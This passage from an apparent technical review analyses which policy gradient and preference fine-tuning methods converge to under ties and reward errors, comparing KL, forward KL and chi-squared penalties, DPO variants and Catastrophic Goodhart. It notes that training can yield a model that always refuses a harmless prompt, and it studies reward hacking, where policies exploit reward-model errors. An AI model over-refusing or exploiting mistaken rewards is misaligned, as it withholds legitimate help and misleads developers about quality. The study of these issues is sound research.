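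An optimal policy always answers well after a question and may ask at any rate. Rescaling within each state would leave the asking rate at 50%. But the answers after a question need a large correction, with a KL of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3, and the Kakade divergence gives that correction more weight the more often the policy asks. Minimizing this divergence makes the odds of asking 0.1^0.9 ≈ 0.126, or a rate of 11%.

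Natural gradient can suppress an acceptable behaviour merely because training started before the model was good at the next step. Early in training, the model usually answers badly after asking a question, so it learns to ask less. Once those answers are good, asking is as valuable as answering directly, but there is no extra reward for returning to the old rate of asking.

### Other generating functions

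Müller and Cayci extend the theorem to other distances by replacing the negative entropy with a convex function ψ of the action probabilities in each state. The second derivatives of ψ define the metric for the steps, and its Bregman divergence, averaged over the states that the first policy visits, replaces the Kakade divergence. If the resulting flow exists for all time, it converges to the optimal policy nearest to π₀ in the new divergence.

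The condition matters because a flow can reach the edge of the set of policies, where some probability is zero, and be unable to continue. The condition holds if the gradient of the generating function on occupancy measures grows without bound at every edge. Negative entropy meets this test because its derivative contains log p. Squared Euclidean distance does not meet it, and in the three-reply example its flow reaches the edge at t = 0.9, after which only the projection keeps the policy valid.

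Changing ψ moves the endpoint of the example:

| ψ | Gradient at p = 0 | Final split between replies 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ Σ p² | finite | 60% / 40% |
| Σ p log p | infinite | 75% / 25% |
| −4 Σ √p | infinite | 83% / 17% |
| −Σ log p | infinite | 87% / 13% |

The steeper ψ is near zero, the more the endpoint favours the reply that was already common. Under the divergence in the last row, every policy without reply 1 is infinitely far from the start, so "nearest" is undefined, even though the flow still settles at a definite point. C-TRPO's logarithmic barrier has the same problem.

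Training with Euclidean projection still reaches the nearest optimal policy in every one-step problem, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The probabilities of all the best replies rise by equal amounts at each training step and never hit zero, so the differences between them never change. In longer problems, an action can look bad early in training and better later. Clipping its probability at zero then cancels part of the early decrease, and the action can end up more common than in the nearest optimal policy.

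### When the reward is the safety requirement

For the firework prompt, the starting model gives detailed figures 50% of the time, explanations 40% and refusals 10%. If developers reward any reply without detailed figures, natural gradient ends with 20% refusals, Euclidean projected gradient with 35% and plain gradient ascent on logits with 0%. All three trained models meet the requirement fully, because none of them ever gives detailed figures. If refusals had started at 30% and explanations at 20%, plain gradient ascent would have ended with a model that always refuses. A developer who measured only the safety score could not distinguish that model from one that always explains.

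Exact ties are rare when a learned model supplies the reward, but near ties behave like ties for a long time. If reply 3 in the earlier example has a reward of 1.01 instead of 1, it is the only optimal reply, and natural gradient eventually gives it all the probability. At t = 5, however, reply 1 has already fallen to 1%, while replies 2 and 3 still have about 73% and 26%. Replies 2 and 3 don't become equally likely until t ≈ 110. A run that stops when the safety score levels off will therefore stop at a policy determined by the geometry.

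Plain gradient ascent can take even longer to recover from early movement toward a suboptimal action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies for the same three-action problem, (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) and (0.01, 0.05, 0.94). Training from the first policy comes close to the optimum within 100 iterations, but training from the second initially moves toward a suboptimal action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

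Ties also complicate the theory of plain gradients. The 2020 paper deals with them by tracking the total probability of all optimal actions, which shows that this total approaches one but not how it is divided among them. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) assumes a unique optimal policy for its convergence rate, because training may settle on one optimal action over another, as it does in the three-reply example.

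### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size, but in one-step problems with exact rewards this doesn't change which policy natural gradient reaches. As *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) explains, the update adds ηr to the logits, where η is the step size and r is the reward. This is the same update as mirror descent with KL. Replies 2 and 3 have equal rewards, so their logits change by the same amount and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 1 for any η.

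With several states the endpoint does depend on η. For a table of softmax logits, each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(ηA), where A is its current advantage, and then rescales. In the clarifying-question example, this changes the final asking rate:

| Step size η | Final rate of asking |
|---|---|
| Infinitely small | 11.2% |
| 0.1 | 10.8% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

Large steps keep penalizing questions based on out-of-date answers. All these policies are optimal, but only the first is nearest in Kakade divergence. Müller and Cayci's result for finite steps covers how fast the reward converges but doesn't identify the final policy.

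Gunasekar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in linear regression. When mirror descent fits the data exactly, it ends at the same solution for any step sizes, even if each step uses a random part of the data. Natural gradient reaches that solution only with infinitely small steps. In the earlier example with two weights, one natural-gradient step of size 0.05, followed by the exact flow, moves the endpoint from (0.5, 0.25) to about (0.511, 0.245). Momentum can also move the endpoint of mirror descent, depending on whether one applies it to the weights or to their transformed values. For steepest descent under a general norm, even infinitely small steps don't always lead to the nearest solution.

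*On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* (Lin and Zhang, 2022) studies finite steps for a range of divergences. Policy mirror descent updates each state's action probabilities by maximizing estimated reward minus a divergence from the current probabilities. With squared Euclidean distance and exact values, it reaches an optimal policy after finitely many steps, even at a constant step size, so it can remove a forbidden action completely. In the three-reply example, a single step of size 0.9 or more is enough. With KL, every action keeps some probability at every finite step, so a forbidden action's probability shrinks as training continues but doesn't reach zero. The theorems don't determine which optimal policy either version reaches.

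### Sampled data

Sampling can have a much larger effect than finite steps on which policy training reaches. A common unbiased estimate of the rewards divides the sampled reply's reward by its probability and sets the other replies' rewards to zero. If the first sample in the example is reply 3, which has a 10% chance, its estimated reward is 1/0.1 = 10. A natural-gradient step with η = 1 then raises its probability from 10% to 99.96%. With η = 0.1, it rises to only 23%.

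The noise continues even after reply 1 disappears. Each new sample of reply 2 or 3 still raises that reply's logit, so their ratio keeps changing at random. Subtracting the average reward before forming the estimate removes this effect, because both remaining replies then have an advantage of zero. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* concludes that natural gradients are preferable to plain ones only when exact gradients are available, because of sampling noise.

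The most detailed result for sampled data comes from Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*. In an actor-critic method, one component (the critic) estimates how good each action is, and the other (the actor) adjusts the policy to match. Their version starts from a uniform policy and learns from one continuous run, with no penalty, no projection and no forced exploration. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features of the states and actions. With high probability, every policy during training then satisfies

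KL(π̄ ‖ π_i) ≤ ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions, the KL is an average over the states that π̄ visits, and π̄ is the optimal policy that divides its probability equally among the best actions in each state. In a one-step problem with a uniform start, π̄ is also the policy that Müller and Cayci's theorem selects. With several states the two can differ, because the Kakade divergence depends on how often the final policy visits each state.

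The bound holds for the whole path, so it rules out the complete loss of any optimal action that π̄ uses. It doesn't show that training converges to π̄, and it is loose. With three actions and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 101. In a problem with one state and two equally good actions, this lets the probability of one of them fall to about 10⁻⁸⁸. The guarantee is also slow to take hold, since its stated probability reaches 90% only in runs of 100 million policy updates. (Müller and Cayci describe the bound as growing with the number of iterations, apparently because they read k as the iteration count.)

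Müller and Cayci also discuss a method by Li, Lan and Zhao that does converge to π̄ in discrete time. It adds an entropy bonus that fades as training continues, so an explicit term in the objective selects the policy. More recent work has concentrated on reward. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) tracks the KL from an optimal policy to the current one throughout its proof, but uses it to bound the shortfall in value.

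### Why the theorem does not cover large networks

All the results that identify a single endpoint for natural gradient assume a table with a separate parameter for every action in every state. A network shares its parameters among states and actions, and this sharing can determine the endpoint whichever distance is used. Suppose the three-reply model has only one adjustable parameter, θ, which multiplies the weight of reply 2 by exp(θ) and the weight of reply 3 by exp(2θ). Raising θ always increases the reward, so natural and plain gradient ascent both keep raising it, differing only in speed. Both converge to (0, 0, 1), which gives all the probability to the reply that started as the rarest. The model cannot represent the KL-nearest optimal policy, with its 75/25 split.

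Theory for shared parameters is still at an early stage. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies plain gradients when logits are linear in fixed features. Its results cover one-step problems, and its proofs need conditions on how the features of different actions relate, even to show that training converges to the best action.

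Large models are usually trained with adaptive optimizers, which rescale each parameter's step according to its past gradients, rather than with natural or plain gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues found that the endpoint of one such optimizer, AdaGrad, depends on the starting point and step size even in linear classification, where steepest descent has a predictable direction. No theorem identifies which of several equally rewarded policies a large network will reach, so any claim that fine-tuning keeps a language model near its starting policy has to be based on measurements of that model.

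## Choosing the penalty in preference fine-tuning

Most preference fine-tuning includes an explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy. People compare pairs of replies to a prompt, and a reward r(y) summarizes their judgements. For each prompt, training then maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π, π_ref)

The reward is an estimate, and it is least reliable for replies that rarely appear in the comparisons. The choice of D strongly affects how much probability these replies can gain.

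### The best policy under each penalty

Suppose D is an f-divergence, and write t for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). With a multiplier λ to keep the total probability at 1, every reply with positive probability must satisfy

r(y) − β f′(t) − λ = 0

For reverse KL, f′(t) = log t + 1, and solving for π gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For forward KL, f′(t) = −1/t, so

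π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

with λ above the highest reward. For chi-squared, f′(t) = 2(t − 1), so the ratio is linear in the reward and clipped at zero:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/(2β))

When nothing needs clipping, λ is the reference policy's average reward. These formulas match the ones for projection onto a cost limit, with reward in place of negative cost. But projection solves for the multiplier that meets the limit, while in preference fine-tuning developers fix β in advance and accept the resulting policy.

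In the firework example, suppose explanations and refusals each earn a reward of 1, detailed figures earn 0, and β = 0.25. The best policy gives detailed figures in 1.8% of replies under reverse KL, 11% under forward KL, and none under chi-squared. Under all three penalties, explanations remain four times as common as refusals. The penalties differ in how they turn differences in reward into differences in probability.

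### A rare reply with a wrong reward

Suppose a bad reply has a base probability of 0.001, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10. Every other reply has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The table shows how often the best policy gives the bad reply with this reward and with a mistaken reward of 20.

| Penalty | Reward of 10 | Reward of 20 | Reward at which the bad reply reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
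| Reverse KL | 95.7% | 99.9998% | 6.9 |
| Forward KL | 90.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.6% | 1.1% | 999 |

The best policy under reverse KL multiplies the odds of the bad reply by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which easily outweighs starting odds of 1 to 999. Forward KL mainly penalizes the loss of the other replies, so a rise in a rare reply hardly affects it. Cutting the other replies' share from 99.9% to 10% gives a penalty of only about 2.3. Chi-squared divides the squared change in the bad reply's probability by its base probability of 0.001. The policy that is best under reverse KL would therefore have a chi-squared penalty of 914, far more than the reward it gains.

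The last column also depends on the base probability. For a reply with a base probability of one in a million, the thresholds are 13.8 for reverse KL, still 2.0 for forward KL, and about a million for chi-squared.

The table exaggerates the difference between the penalties because the same β gives them different strengths. Reverse KL also holds the bad reply to 0.6% at a reward of 10 if β is 5.57, and forward KL does so if β is 11.9. Even with β matched this way, the penalties respond differently to a larger error. If the mistaken reward doubles to 20, the bad reply rises to 1.1% under chi-squared, 3.5% under reverse KL and about 40% under forward KL. Under forward KL, a rare reply stays rare while its reward advantage r is below β, but once r is well above β, the reply's share is about 1 − β/r, however rare it was.

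The chi-squared penalty limits rare good replies in the same way. Even if the rare reply were really the best answer, the model would give it only 0.6% of the time at β = 1.

### How DPO uses the reverse-KL formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use the reverse-KL formula without computing Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

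The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, sets the probability that people prefer reply y_w to reply y_l at σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Both rewards contain the same β log Z, which cancels. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) therefore trains the policy by minimizing

−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

averaged over recorded comparisons in which people preferred y_w. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l and gives more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The method works best when the reference policy produced the compared replies. If that model is unavailable, they make a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred replies.

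The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred reply 40% of the time, the rejected reply 40% and everything else 20%. One trained model gives them 64%, 16% and 20%, and another gives them 4%, 1% and 95%. Both trained models make the preferred reply four times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss on this pair, even though the second moves most of its probability to replies that nobody compared.

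*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes the general criticism that DPO has no explicit regularizer and that its guarantees need the data to cover the relevant replies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one remedy, SPO, which adds a KL term computed over the model's whole output distribution.

### Replacing the log-ratio

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to other f-divergences. The best policy satisfies r(y) = β f′(t) + λ, and λ cancels between the two replies just as β log Z did. Their method, f-DPO, therefore replaces each log-ratio in the loss with f′(t).

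This works only if every reply keeps a positive probability. When a reply's probability is zero, the constraint that it can't go lower adds a multiplier to that reply's equation. The multiplier differs between replies, so it doesn't cancel. Wang and colleagues rule out zeros by requiring that f′ be invertible and undefined at zero. In the cases that qualify, f′ falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero, much like the steepness condition in Müller and Cayci's theorem. Wang and colleagues also assume that the reference policy gives every reply a positive probability.

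| Penalty | f′(t) | As t approaches 0 | Qualifies for f-DPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log t + 1 | −∞ | Yes |
| Forward KL | −1/t | −∞ | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | log[2t/(1 + t)] | −∞ | Yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − t^−α)/α | −∞ | Yes |
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | −2 | No |
| Total variation | −½ or ½ | −½ | No |

Under chi-squared, a ratio of zero means only that the reward is at or below some threshold. Under total variation, the ratio doesn't determine the reward either, because f′ takes just two values.

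Wang and colleagues also give a simpler formula, in which the best policy is π_ref(y)·(f′)⁻¹(r(y)/β) divided by a normalizing constant. That formula is correct for reverse KL but not in general. With forward KL and positive rewards, it would make a reply less likely as its reward rose. The f-DPO loss doesn't depend on this formula.

The replacement changes how a policy can express a strong preference. Suppose β = 1 and the data imply that the preferred reply's reward is 10 higher than the rejected reply's. DPO can match this by multiplying the preferred reply's probability by e¹⁰ and leaving the rejected reply's unchanged. Under forward KL, f′ is −1 at a ratio of 1 and always negative, so raising the preferred reply's ratio from 1 can add at most 1 to the difference. The policy has to make up the rest by cutting the rejected reply to less than a tenth of its base probability.

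### The case for reverse KL

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the reverse-KL penalty a statistical justification. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each reply, and the best policy is the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) includes β in the equivalence, which follows from writing π* for the best policy and rearranging the objective:

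Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Since β log Z doesn't depend on π, maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), a standard way to approximate a posterior.

This reading explains the form of the penalty, but it doesn't protect against bad evidence. In the rare-reply example, a reward of 10 counts as evidence of 22,000 to 1 in favour of the bad reply. Bayes' rule then gives that reply a probability of 95.7%, which is correct only if the evidence is really that strong.

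Reverse KL is also easy to estimate because it averages over the trained policy's outputs, which reinforcement learning already samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* describes subtracting the log-ratio from each sampled reply's reward or adding a KL term to the loss. Forward KL is harder to estimate from the same samples. If the trained policy gives a reply a hundredth as often as the reference does, that reply contributes about −4.6 to a sampled reverse KL and 460 to a sampled forward KL. Wang and colleagues found that forward-KL penalties in the reward made training unstable because such variable rewards were hard for the algorithm to predict.

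Another advantage of the reverse-KL penalty is its simple optimum, from which DPO follows directly. But *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the developers of another method, EXO, argue that DPO introduces bias because it fits the best policy, π*, by minimizing a forward KL, despite its reverse-KL penalty. EXO instead minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*).

*Beyond RLHF* questions the penalized objective. More data makes the reward more accurate, so the penalty's weight β should shrink. But as β approaches zero, the best policy gives only the highest-reward reply to each prompt, and if β stays fixed, the penalty keeps limiting how much the policy can learn from the data. The paper instead assumes that people's preferences reflect an ideal policy, and that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends on that policy's probabilities raised to a power γ. Minimizing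 KL(π ‖ ideal policy) then gives the usual objective plus a bonus for varied output.

The paper proves that the forward KL from the ideal policy to the trained one shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate policies that includes the ideal one, bounded rewards, and adequate coverage by the data. The bound is better for the reverse-KL method than for a DPO-like method, and this difference supports training on the model's own samples. The result gives little guidance on which penalty should keep the model near its reference.

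### Chi-squared regularization and χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty when training uses a fixed set of comparisons. Their argument concerns how errors in the reward carry over to a new policy. Let e(y) be the error for reply y, and let ε² be the average squared error under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

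Σ π(y) |e(y)| ≤ ε√C, with C = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) = 1 + χ²(π, π_ref)

In the rare-reply example, ε² is only 0.1 because the reference rarely gives the bad reply. For the best policy under reverse KL, C is about 915 and the bound is 9.57, almost exactly the true average error. For the chi-squared policy, C is about 1.03 and the bound is 0.32. A penalty of b·C limits the possible error, because ε√C − bC can't exceed ε²/(4b), whatever policy training chooses.

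Pure chi-squared doesn't qualify for f-DPO, so Huang and colleagues add reverse KL to it. Their divergence uses

f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t, with f′(t) = t + log t

The method, χPO, is DPO with t + log t in place of log t, plus a cap on the size of the difference between the two replies. At small t the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, and at large t the linear term dominates. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy can multiply a reply's probability by roughly 1 + R/β at most, compared with exp(R/β) under reverse KL alone. In the rare-reply example at β = 1, the mixed penalty gives the bad reply 0.9% of the time at a reward of 10 and 1.8% at a reward of 20. (Huang and colleagues' chi-squared term has a factor of ½, so the same β makes it half as strong as the chi-squared penalty in the table.)

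The new term also distinguishes the two models that DPO treated alike. The difference between the preferred and rejected replies is 1.46 for the model that moved 95% of its probability elsewhere and 2.59 for the other, so the first model has the higher loss.

Huang and colleagues' main theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
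- The reference policy generated both replies in each of the n comparisons.
- The set of policies that the model can represent includes the best policy under the mixed penalty.
- The differences in reward that these policies imply are at most V.

Let C* be the value of C for any policy one wants to compete with. With high probability, the trained policy's true average reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

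V e^(2R) √(C*L/n) + βC* + V² e^(4R) L/(βn)

where L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. With the best β, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C*/n). The data need to cover only the policy one wants to match, whereas known guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy the model might reach. The result holds for any weight on the KL term between 0 and 1, as long as it is positive, so chi-squared provides the protection.

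The guarantee is much weaker in practice than it looks. At R = 10, the factor e^(2R) is about 485 million, so n must exceed 10¹⁷ before the first term can be small. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model and find it in all earlier work. The best β depends on quantities that developers don't know, and the paper gives no method for choosing it from data. A β chosen without that knowledge gives the weaker rate C*/√n. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have this type of guarantee for preferences that don't come from a reward, such as cyclic ones.

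An example with four replies illustrates the difference. A dependable reply has a base probability of ½ and a reward of ½. Two rare replies each have a base probability of 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The last reply has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that none of the n comparisons includes either rare reply. The fitted reward can then have their values swapped.

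Suppose this happens with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. The best policy under reverse KL, which is DPO's target, gives the worthless rare reply 96% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.02. The χPO policy gives that reply 0.5% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.497. DPO also cuts the probability of the dependable reply from 50% to 4%, which may help explain why it sometimes lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected replies.

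A larger β fixes most of DPO's problem in this example. At β = 0.14, DPO earns about 0.47, so this example of four replies doesn't show that DPO fails at every β. Huang and colleagues prove that stronger claim with a more elaborate construction. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, a common remedy, also fails in that construction.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, cite a partial defence of KL, a 2025 proof by Zhao and colleagues that KL-regularized learning from fixed data can succeed when the data cover a single policy. The proof concerns how efficiently an algorithm can learn the best KL-penalized policy. It doesn't show that this policy earns enough true reward, which is what Huang and colleagues dispute.

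### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with no upper limit. In the paper, the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax), so extreme values are rare but still matter.

Their first theorem assumes that the reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the reference policy. There are then policies with both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small reverse KL from the reference. To prove this, they take the replies with rewards above a threshold T and raise the total probability of those replies to c/T. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL shrinks to zero as T grows.

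For example, suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so its average reward is 1.5. With c = 10, the new average is about 16.5 at both thresholds below. The table also gives forward KL and chi-squared for the same policies.

| Threshold T | Share of replies above T | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.010 | 100,000 |
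| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 10 million |

With a light tail such as e^(−x), the reverse KL of the same change stays near 10 for any large T. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small reverse KL limits the rise in average reward when rewards are light-tailed.

Forward KL is more exposed to this problem. Its penalty for the change is about c/T regardless of the tail, so it fails for every reward without an upper limit. Its optimum requires a λ above the highest reward, which is impossible for such rewards. Chi-squared is more robust because the average reward can rise by at most √(χ² × variance), where the variance is that of the reward under the reference policy. If this variance is finite, a small enough chi-squared divergence rules out a large rise.

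Another theorem extends the reverse-KL result to language models, assuming the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value has a light tail but the learned reward has a heavy one, some policies get enormous learned rewards with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but their true value is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

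They also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This is because exp(U/β) in the reverse-KL formula splits into exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), so the error has no effect on how training reweights true value. However, the tails must be thinner than the theorem states, because with an exponential tail, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no best policy exists.

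Independence is doubtful in practice, and an error that averages zero at every level of true value isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, V has a standard normal distribution, and the reward is wrong only for replies with V between −1 and 1. Selecting replies with ever higher learned rewards then favours mediocre replies with large positive errors, so the average true value of the selected replies never grows far beyond 1.

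Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies exist near the reference, but they caution that training may not find them. They think failure is more likely if developers keep adjusting β to hold the KL at a fixed value. A bounded reward prevents the problem, but any reward model that scores texts of limited length is technically bounded, so the practical risk depends on whether its rewards behave as if heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

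The two reward models tested mostly appeared light-tailed. A search found token sequences that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored highly, but giving the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL of 13.35. A stronger search might find worse cases. Clipping the reward would remove the tail, but it would also hide real differences in tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading shares.

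### Guarantees for learning with fresh feedback

Huang and colleagues' analysis assumes a fixed dataset. Wu and colleagues analyse training that keeps collecting comparisons of the model's own replies, which can reveal that a high reward was wrong. Their results cover every f-divergence that qualifies for f-DPO, including χPO's combination of chi-squared and KL but not chi-squared alone.

One of their algorithms adds a bonus to the estimated reward of replies it has little data on. Over T rounds, its total shortfall grows in proportion to log T times a measure of how complex the possible rewards are. For linear rewards, that measure can also grow with log T.

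The bonus takes a lot of computation, so the other algorithm mainly samples replies whose probabilities would change most if the estimated reward changed slightly. Under reverse KL, these are the replies to which the current policy already gives high probability. Under other divergences, the sampling distribution differs from the policy. This algorithm's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T once T is large.

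The bounds also contain a constant that depends on the divergence. For the bonus algorithm, this constant is the largest value of 1/(t f″(t)) over the policies that training might reach. That expression is 1 for reverse KL, 1/(1 + 2t) for reverse KL plus chi-squared, and t for forward KL. The constant is therefore below 1 for the mixed penalty but can be very large for forward KL. In the rare-reply example, t is 900 for the bad reply.

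These guarantees give limited help in choosing a penalty. Wu and colleagues score a policy by its reward minus the penalty, using the same divergence as in training, and measure how far it falls short of the best possible score. A small shortfall means that the trained policy is close to the best one under that penalty, even if another penalty would have led to a better model. The theory also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and 1, and a finite list of possible reward functions that includes the true one. The experiments are simulations with ten possible replies and linear rewards, so they don't test whether the predicted ranking of penalties holds for language models.

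## Comparing penalties fairly, and what the comparisons found

A test that gives two penalties the same β partly compares how strong they are at that setting. If a model answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, then at β = 0.25 the best policy is right 93% of the time under reverse KL, 81% under forward KL and 52% under chi-squared. These results don't show that reverse KL is the better choice, because forward KL also reaches 93% at β = 0.087, and chi-squared does at β = 0.109.

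### Matching the runs

A fair comparison requires sweeping β separately for each penalty, over a range wide enough for the success rates to overlap, and then comparing runs that reached the same reward or success rate. The starting model, reference policy, prompts, optimizer and number of updates should stay the same, and each setting needs several random seeds.

Comparing runs at the same distance can decide the result in advance. At a given reverse KL from the reference, the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty earns at least as much reward as any other, so a plot of reward against reverse KL favours that penalty. The distance must also be measured the same way for every method. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* sweeps β and plots reward against KL for its own algorithm, DAR, and several others. For DAR, the plotted KL gives 10% of the weight to divergence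 from the original model and 90% to divergence from the most recent policy. DAR can therefore move far from the original model while its plotted KL stays small.

Equal reward doesn't mean equal quality either. Reducing the weight on the original model in DAR raised measured performance, but at zero weight the replies became needlessly long and 8% of them lacked an end marker.

Runs with matched rewards therefore need to be compared on other measurements. One is diversity, which includes how many different correct solutions a model gives. Another is calibration, or whether answers to which the model assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. For safety, developers need the rates of both harmful replies and refusals on harmless prompts, since a model can give fewer harmful replies by refusing more harmless prompts. Harmful replies are often rare, which makes small test sets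 unreliable. To distinguish a harmful-reply rate of 1% from one of 2% with the usual 80% power, a test needs about 2,300 replies from each model.

### When replies are simply right or wrong

With a right-or-wrong reward, the average reward on a prompt is the success rate s. Among policies with the same s, the best under a penalty is the one nearest to the reference. The earlier proof for limits on one class of replies shows that this policy is the same for every strictly convex f-divergence. It multiplies the reference probabilities of correct replies by one factor and those of wrong replies by another. The divergence and β affect only s. If two runs have the same s on a prompt, their ideal policies are identical there, with the same diversity, calibration and rate of harmful replies. For example, if 5% of the reference's correct replies contain dangerous details, so will 5% of the ideal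 policy's correct replies under every such penalty.

The result also covers Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of reward. GRPO samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves that, for large groups, this amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin √s instead of s. This objective still depends on rewards only through s, so the nearest policy is the same.

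The success rates must match on each prompt, however, and not just on average. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives a different relation between s, β and the reference policy's success rate s₀ for each divergence:

- Reverse KL: log[s/(1 − s)] − log[s₀/(1 − s₀)] = 1/β
- Forward KL: (s − s₀)/[s(1 − s)] = 1/β
- Chi-squared: (s − s₀)/[s₀(1 − s₀)] = 1/(2β), up to s = 1

Suppose one prompt has a base success rate of 50% and another has 5%, and β is set for each penalty so that the average success rate is 73.3%. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four sampled replies is correct.

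| Penalty | Success on easy prompt | Success on hard prompt | Average pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 95.3% | 51.4% | 97.2% |
| Forward KL | 83.8% | 62.9% | 99.0% |
| Chi-squared | 100% | 46.6% | 95.9% |

Forward KL has the highest pass@4 because it improves the hard prompt more than the other two penalties do. On each prompt, the mix of correct replies is the same under all three penalties. Here pass@k reflects only how each penalty divides its gains between prompts, even though researchers often treat it as a measure of diversity. Comparing prompts with similar base success rates removes most of this effect.

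If matched runs still differ on a single prompt, the difference must come from something other than the ideal objective. The optimizer may have stopped early or favoured one of several tied replies, the code may have estimated the penalty badly, or the model may be unable to represent the ideal policy. With rewards that take three or more values, the choice of distance can affect the result even in the ideal case. In the earlier example with safe, borderline and severe replies, four distances gave the same expected cost, but the rate of severe replies ranged from 0.6% to 1.6%.

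### Forward against reverse KL in experiments

In 2023, Wang and colleagues published the first broad comparison of divergences in preference fine-tuning, using f-DPO, which measures distance from a fixed reference policy. They reported that choosing a divergence involves a trade-off between agreement with preferences and variety of output, and that the choice also affects calibration. Some of that trade-off could come from differences in penalty strength, because the same β has a different effect under each divergence.

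Three later papers directly test the two KL directions in reinforcement learning: the DAR paper, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, and *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the developers of χPO). None of these papers reports matching the strength of the penalties, and each measures distance from a different policy.

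| Test | Distance from | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* | Previous policy | Qwen2-7B, helpful dialogue | Forward KL steadier, but lower final reward |
| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | Fixed reference | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Reverse KL mostly better |
| Huang and colleagues | Filtered copy of the current policy | Qwen3-14B-Base, mathematics | Forward KL better |

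**Distance from the previous policy.** The DAR paper compared the two directions of KL on a version of PPO, since DAR itself requires reverse KL. This version penalized distance from both the original model and the previous policy. The penalty for distance from the original model was reverse KL in every run, and only the other penalty changed direction. (The paper's main text calls KL(trained ‖ reference) "forward", while the appendix with this test calls it "reverse", as here.) Over three seeds, forward KL gave steadier learning curves but a lower final reward, as scored by a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The paper attributes the lower reward to forward KL making the policy too conservative to find high-reward replies.

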